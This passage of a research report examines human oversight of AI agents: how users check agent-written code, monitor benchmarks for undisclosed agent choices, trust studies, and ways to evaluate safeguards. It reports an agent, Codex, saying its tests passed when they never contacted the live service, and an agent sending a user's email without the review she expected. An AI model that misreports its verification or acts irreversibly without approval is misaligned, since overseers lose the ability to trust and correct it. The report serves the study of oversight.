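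Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, users did more than run the required tests, but often they ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing it with a cancelled charge would have missed the mistake, while testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

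In five cases, participants produced a result that revealed the mistake but didn't recognise what it meant. So showing users the evidence isn't always enough for them to notice a mistake.

The time people spent on a task was a better sign of success than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had done. The share of hidden mistakes they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, perhaps partly through practice. Their average confidence hardly changed, and they got no better at judging whether their checks had worked.

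People can judge some kinds of success well. *TraceMind* (2026) tested users on the information in text they had produced with a language model. Their answers were correct 10% of the time at the lowest confidence rating and 92% at the highest. People may find it easier to tell whether they remember a fact than whether a program is missing a rule they never thought about.

### Can a monitor show users where to look?

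A monitor is a model that reads another agent's work and points out what the user should check. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent didn't disclose. The monitor must also cite the evidence, so that the user doesn't have to take its word. The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 cases from software projects:

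- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a project's documentation. The monitor must find the choices in the code that the documentation no longer covers, such as how to score an unanswered question.
- **SilentSwap** makes five changes to the code that contradict the documentation but pass the existing tests. One example replaces a requirement for an exact match with one for a similar meaning.
- **FeedbackTrace** is the set of real coding sessions, mentioned earlier, that stop just before the user objects to something the agent did.

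On FeedbackTrace, the best monitors cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 55% of sessions, or 61% with software that organised the record for them. They did worse on long records, where users need the most help. Without the software, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions and 42% on the longest third.

Sun and colleagues also tested for false alarms, using 50 sessions that contained a choice worth disclosing and 50 that did not. These are the results with the organising software:

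| Monitor | Flagged when there was something to disclose | Flagged when there was nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly every important choice, but also almost everything else, so a user would learn little from its alerts. GLM-5.3 was more selective but missed almost half of the important choices. If one session in ten contained something to disclose, about 27% of its alerts would be correct.

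Monitors can also fail to interpret evidence correctly when they have it. The researchers examined these three models' failures on FeedbackTrace and found that the necessary evidence was in the model's input in every case, so a better search tool would not have fixed them.

AgentMonBench measures whether a monitor finds the right evidence. It had no human users, so a separate experiment would have to test whether people make better decisions after seeing that evidence.

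### When users want to be asked

*Assistant or Actor?*, published in July 2026, examined how trust changes from one task to another. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw for five tasks and rated each on scales from 1 to 5:

| Task | How well it went | Trust in the agent | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
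| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check coursework before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers had classed the coursework check as the highest-stakes task, but students trusted the agent with it about as much as with finding a date. Students could still look at the file before submitting it, whereas they couldn't take back the email once it had gone to someone else. The researchers therefore suggest that irreversibility and visibility to other people reduce trust more than high stakes alone.

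All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them. One admitted telling it to send the message but had still expected to review it first. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret," in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without final approval. In a milder case, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without mentioning it.

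The study can't establish that irreversibility caused the drop in trust, because the students did the tasks in the same order and the email task also had the lowest rating for how well it went. They may have trusted the agent less because its work was worse. The documents were invented, and the email went to a test account. The students used only one agent, in a version that sends email without a preview. People with less technical experience might react differently. The ratings also don't measure whether the agent deserved the students' trust.

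### How to judge a safeguard on both aims

To test a safeguard, researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without it on the same tasks. Some of the agent's work should contain known errors, preferably about as rare as in ordinary use. Six measures then cover security, confidence and cost:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Harm prevented | The difference in total losses with and without the safeguard |
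| Acceptable actions blocked | The share of good actions that the safeguard or the user stops |
| Interruptions | The number of questions and alerts per task |
| Time spent | The user's minutes, including checking and redoing work |
| Errors users detect | The share of wrong results that users reject |
| Match between confidence and outcome | How likely users think the work is to be right, compared with how often it is |

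Records from ordinary use rarely contain enough information to calculate the last two measures. As *Autonomous Research Agents* points out, a log of approvals looks the same whether the user checked the work or approved it without reading it.

In this invented comparison, a bank holds an assistant's payments until the user approves them. Three groups of users review the same 100 payments, 20 of which would go to the wrong account. The first group sees only the amount and the company. The second also sees a summary from the assistant: "I checked the bill, and this is the right account." The third group gets a link that opens the bill beside the payment, with both account numbers highlighted.

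| | Amount and company | With summary | With link to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments stopped, of 20 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Correct payments refused, of 80 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Approved payments that were correct | 82% | 82% | 95% |
| Average confidence in approved payments | 82% | 95% | 95% |
| Total reviewing time | 17 min | 20 min | 50 min |

The summary and the link raise users' confidence to the same level, but that confidence is well-founded only with the link. The link takes 30 minutes longer and stops 12 more wrong payments, or one for every two and a half minutes of extra work. If the bank asked users only how confident they felt, it would rate the two designs equally and probably choose the summary because it is faster.

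Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested HANSEL, a real design similar to the link. The software picks out the web pages an agent relied on and shows working copies of them, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. Fourteen people checked answers to eight questions, half of which the agent had got wrong. They used HANSEL for half the questions and ordinary links to the sources for the rest. They could see the full record of the agent's steps throughout.

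With HANSEL, people's average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, and the time they took to reach a correct answer fell from 168 to 130 seconds. When the agent was wrong, they found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports the gains in confidence and speed, but it was too small to show whether people became better at correcting errors.

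Incomplete evidence can also mislead. In a separate test, HANSEL found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant. If a page it missed would have revealed a mistake, the pages it found may make the wrong answer look well supported.

### Where security and confidence conflict

A safeguard can serve both aims by stopping an error and letting the user see it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had visibly failed its tests. When a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden mistake, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful.

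Visible checks can also reassure users without protecting them. In one demonstration by Sun and colleagues, Codex reported that all its tests of a connection to an outside service had passed, but the tests had only reused a stored response and never contacted the service. When the researchers added their review software, Codex disclosed that the live connection was still unverified. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

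Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied 303 people using agents that attackers had manipulated, and found that security warnings often increased trust in the agent. They suggest that people took the warnings as a sign of transparency. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), by contrast, chatbot users' overall trust didn't measurably change, and 38 of 45 said that warnings had made them more cautious while they continued to find AI useful. These self-reports don't show that users caught more errors.

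The effect of passing tests is harder to isolate. In Dissanayake's experiment, all the code with hidden mistakes passed the tests, and there was no comparison group without tests, so we can't tell how much of the misplaced confidence came from the passing tests.

Silent checks, such as the payment cap that Ruth's bank never mentioned, have the opposite problem. If the bank also stopped nine of every ten wrong payments without telling her, she would see only one in ten of the agent's wrong payments. On an account without the check, she would then face ten times as many as she expected. None of these experiments measured how users' trust changes when a check hides an agent's mistakes.

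A regular report of stopped or reversed actions would reduce this problem without interrupting the user each time. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes a related measure for developers, which would lower an agent's reputation score every time software has to reverse one of its actions. It compares this to aviation safety programmes, which record near misses even when nobody was hurt.

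The same paper argues that easy recovery from mistakes can create moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else bears the consequences. A developer who knows that software will undo most mistakes may let an agent guess more often, while others bear the burden of the repeated repairs. Users might also give the agent riskier work because they feel protected. Safety researchers call this risk compensation, and have long debated whether seat belts and better brakes lead people to drive less carefully.

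Evidence from outside AI is mixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review from 2000 that found risk compensation in some settings but not others, depending on how visible the safety measure was, how much people thought it helped, whether they had a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they had. By that reasoning, a prominent undo button is more likely to encourage risky delegation than a spending cap the user has forgotten, but this has not been measured for agents.

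Giving an agent riskier work can be reasonable. If a safeguard prevents 80% of the harm, a user can delegate five times as much risky work before the expected loss returns to its original level, and may get far more done. The danger is that the safeguard doesn't cover the new work. If Ruth can restore any file her assistant damages, she may start letting it send emails too, even though she can't undo a sent email by restoring files.

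To measure whether a safeguard leads users to delegate riskier tasks, researchers would have to give it to randomly chosen users and record what they delegate over several weeks. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks instead. These can't show this effect, because the researchers choose the agent's tasks in advance.
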